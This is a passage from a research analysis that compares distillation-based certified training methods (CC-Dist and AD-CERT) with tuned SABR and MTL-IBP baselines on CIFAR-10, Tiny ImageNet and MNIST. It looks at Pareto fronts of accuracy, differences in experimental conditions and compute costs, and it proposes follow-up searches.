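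| Test | AD-CERT | CC-Dist, retrained by Melis and colleagues | CC-Dist, De Palma's first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 65.20 | 81.04 / 59.80 | 81.55 / 64.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49 / 35.60 | 54.32 / 34.55 | 55.13 / 35.52 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38 / 27.68 | 43.79 / 23.57 | 43.78 / 27.88 |

(Each pair gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.)

On CIFAR-10, De Palma's networks dominate the retrained ones, so the retrained baseline was undertuned or limited by the software. At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 5.40 points higher than the retrained network's but only 0.60 points higher than that of De Palma's network. On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT leads the retrained network by 4.11 points, but De Palma's network dominates the AD-CERT one.

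Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. They name the teacher as the main remaining difference, since α and the L1 weight matched the original. The teacher probably can't explain most of the gap at 2/255. The two teachers had similar accuracies, and even using a teacher with no adversarial training lowered the certified accuracy of De Palma's student by only 2.1 points. Another possible cause is that the two code bases handle batch normalisation differently.

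### The reported networks beside the fronts

The next table compares each paper's main results with the pooled SABR and MTL-IBP fronts. "Beyond" means that the new network dominates at least one network on the fronts and that no network on the fronts dominates it.

| Test | New network | A nearby tuned network | Position of the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist, 81.55 / 64.60 | SABR, 81.96 / 64.11 | Beyond |
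| | AD-CERT, 79.21 / 65.08 | MTL-IBP, 79.10 / 64.61 | Beyond |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist, 55.13 / 35.52 | MTL-IBP, 55.03 / 34.72 | Beyond |
| | AD-CERT, 53.69 / 35.84 | MTL-IBP, 51.87 / 35.74 | Beyond |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist, 43.78 / 27.88 | SABR, 42.10 / 27.42 | Beyond |
| | AD-CERT, 40.06 / 28.19 | SABR, 40.61 / 28.86 | Dominated |

Kaulen and colleagues give exact figures for only some networks on each front, but the remaining networks can't change these results. For example, to dominate CC-Dist at 2/255, a SABR network would need at least 64.60% certified accuracy, and SABR's highest is 64.49%.

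CC-Dist's clearest success is on Tiny ImageNet, where its six-run average has 1.8 points more natural accuracy than SABR's middle network and slightly more certified accuracy. No network on either front has natural accuracy as high. Its advantage is less clear at 2/255. There, its six-run average of 81.59% natural and 64.43% certified accuracy neither dominates nor is dominated by the listed networks on the pooled front, so it lies on the front rather than beyond it.

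The tuning search did poorly at 8/255, so a result beyond its fronts is little evidence that distillation helps. De Palma's first CC-IBP run, which had no teacher, also lies beyond them, with 54.46% natural and 35.42% certified accuracy.

AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than any network on the tuned fronts, but only narrowly. It leads the best tuned network by 0.47 points at 2/255 and 0.10 at 8/255, both below the half-point threshold that Kaulen and colleagues use. At 8/255, AD-CERT also has 1.8 points more natural accuracy than the best tuned network, which makes the result more useful than the 0.10-point lead alone. The 8/255 result does not depend on one lucky seed, since three training runs averaged 53.76% natural and 35.78% certified accuracy.

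The claim fails on Tiny ImageNet, where tuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% certified accuracy, 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, with almost the same natural accuracy. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CTBench's MTL-IBP network, which used α = 0.05, but for AD-CERT they lowered α to 0.005 and doubled the attack radius. The search led to similar changes in MTL-IBP's settings, so much of AD-CERT's four-point gain in natural accuracy over CTBench's network may come from these settings rather than the teacher.

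On MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3, AD-CERT has 98.85% natural and 93.98% certified accuracy. It dominates the listed SABR and MTL-IBP networks, but tuned IBP certifies two more images out of 10,000.

At 2/255, Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition provides a harder test than the fronts. It lists a standard CNN7, trained with MTL-IBP, that dominates both distilled networks with 83.54% natural and 66.04% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP uses no teacher, so neither distilled network's result at this radius shows that distillation reaches accuracies that MTL-IBP cannot.

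### Unequal conditions

All these students are CNN7 networks, and so are their teachers, although Melis and colleagues shrank the output of the last convolution on Tiny ImageNet to save compute. Training lengths are similar too, at 160 epochs for the two smaller radii and 240 or 260 for 8/255. Other differences favour one side or the other:

- Both distillation papers trained on 128 images per step, which gives them an advantage over the search with its 512.
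- AD-CERT averages the network's weights over several points in training, which was not part of the search.
- De Palma ran the OVAL verifier for up to 600 seconds per image, and Melis and colleagues allowed 400 seconds for branch and bound. The networks on the fronts had 1,000 seconds, which probably raised their certified accuracy slightly.
- All three studies tuned on the evaluation images, but the fronts contain the best of 300 single runs per method. CC-Dist's averages have much less of this selection bias.

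Using a teacher also takes more compute. In De Palma's measurements, CC-Dist took about 17% more training time than CC-IBP at 2/255, including the teacher, and 70% more on Tiny ImageNet. Estimated verification time rose by 55% and 73%, respectively. With the same compute, researchers could test more configurations of a method without a teacher.

AD-CERT's dominated network on Tiny ImageNet is weak evidence against the method, because it shows only that one configuration was poor after little tuning. A single point beyond the front is better evidence for a method, but only near that point's balance of natural and certified accuracy.

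### What a front for each method would settle

The main open question is whether the gains from distillation and tuning are additive. At 2/255, De Palma's SABR baseline averaged 79.38% natural and 63.54% certified accuracy. Adding a teacher raised these to 81.22% and 64.33%. Kaulen and colleagues reached 81.96% and 64.11% by tuning SABR without a teacher. The two improvements are similar in size and might overlap. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR with a teacher has 1.8 points more natural accuracy than SABR's middle tuned network and almost the same certified accuracy, so distillation may provide a gain there that tuning does not.

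Neither paper uses the Pareto protocol. De Palma's paper came out four months before the study by Kaulen and colleagues. Melis and colleagues published in the same month as that study and do not cite it. Preprint listings since June 2026 do not seem to include any paper that adopts, criticises or extends the protocol, although one may have appeared elsewhere.

Version 1.0.0 of CTRAIN, from October 2026, includes CC-Dist, so a search is possible. It would need to cover β and the teacher's training settings as well as the usual ones. At De Palma's training speed on an older graphics processor, training 300 students at 2/255 would take about 1,340 hours, and training a new teacher for each would add 185. On Tiny ImageNet, the students would take about 4,530 hours and the teachers 2,890, so it would make sense to train a few teachers once and let the search choose among them. A search guided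 by the proxy objective might settle on too little distillation, because certified accuracy peaked at a lower β with incomplete verifiers than with branch and bound.

A first test of AD-CERT would take much less compute, because its loss differs from MTL-IBP's only in the attack term. One could retrain the two tuned MTL-IBP configurations for Tiny ImageNet with several seeds, replacing the correct labels in that term with a teacher's probabilities. If certified accuracy rose above the 30.67% that MTL-IBP reached without a teacher, the teacher would be the likely reason.
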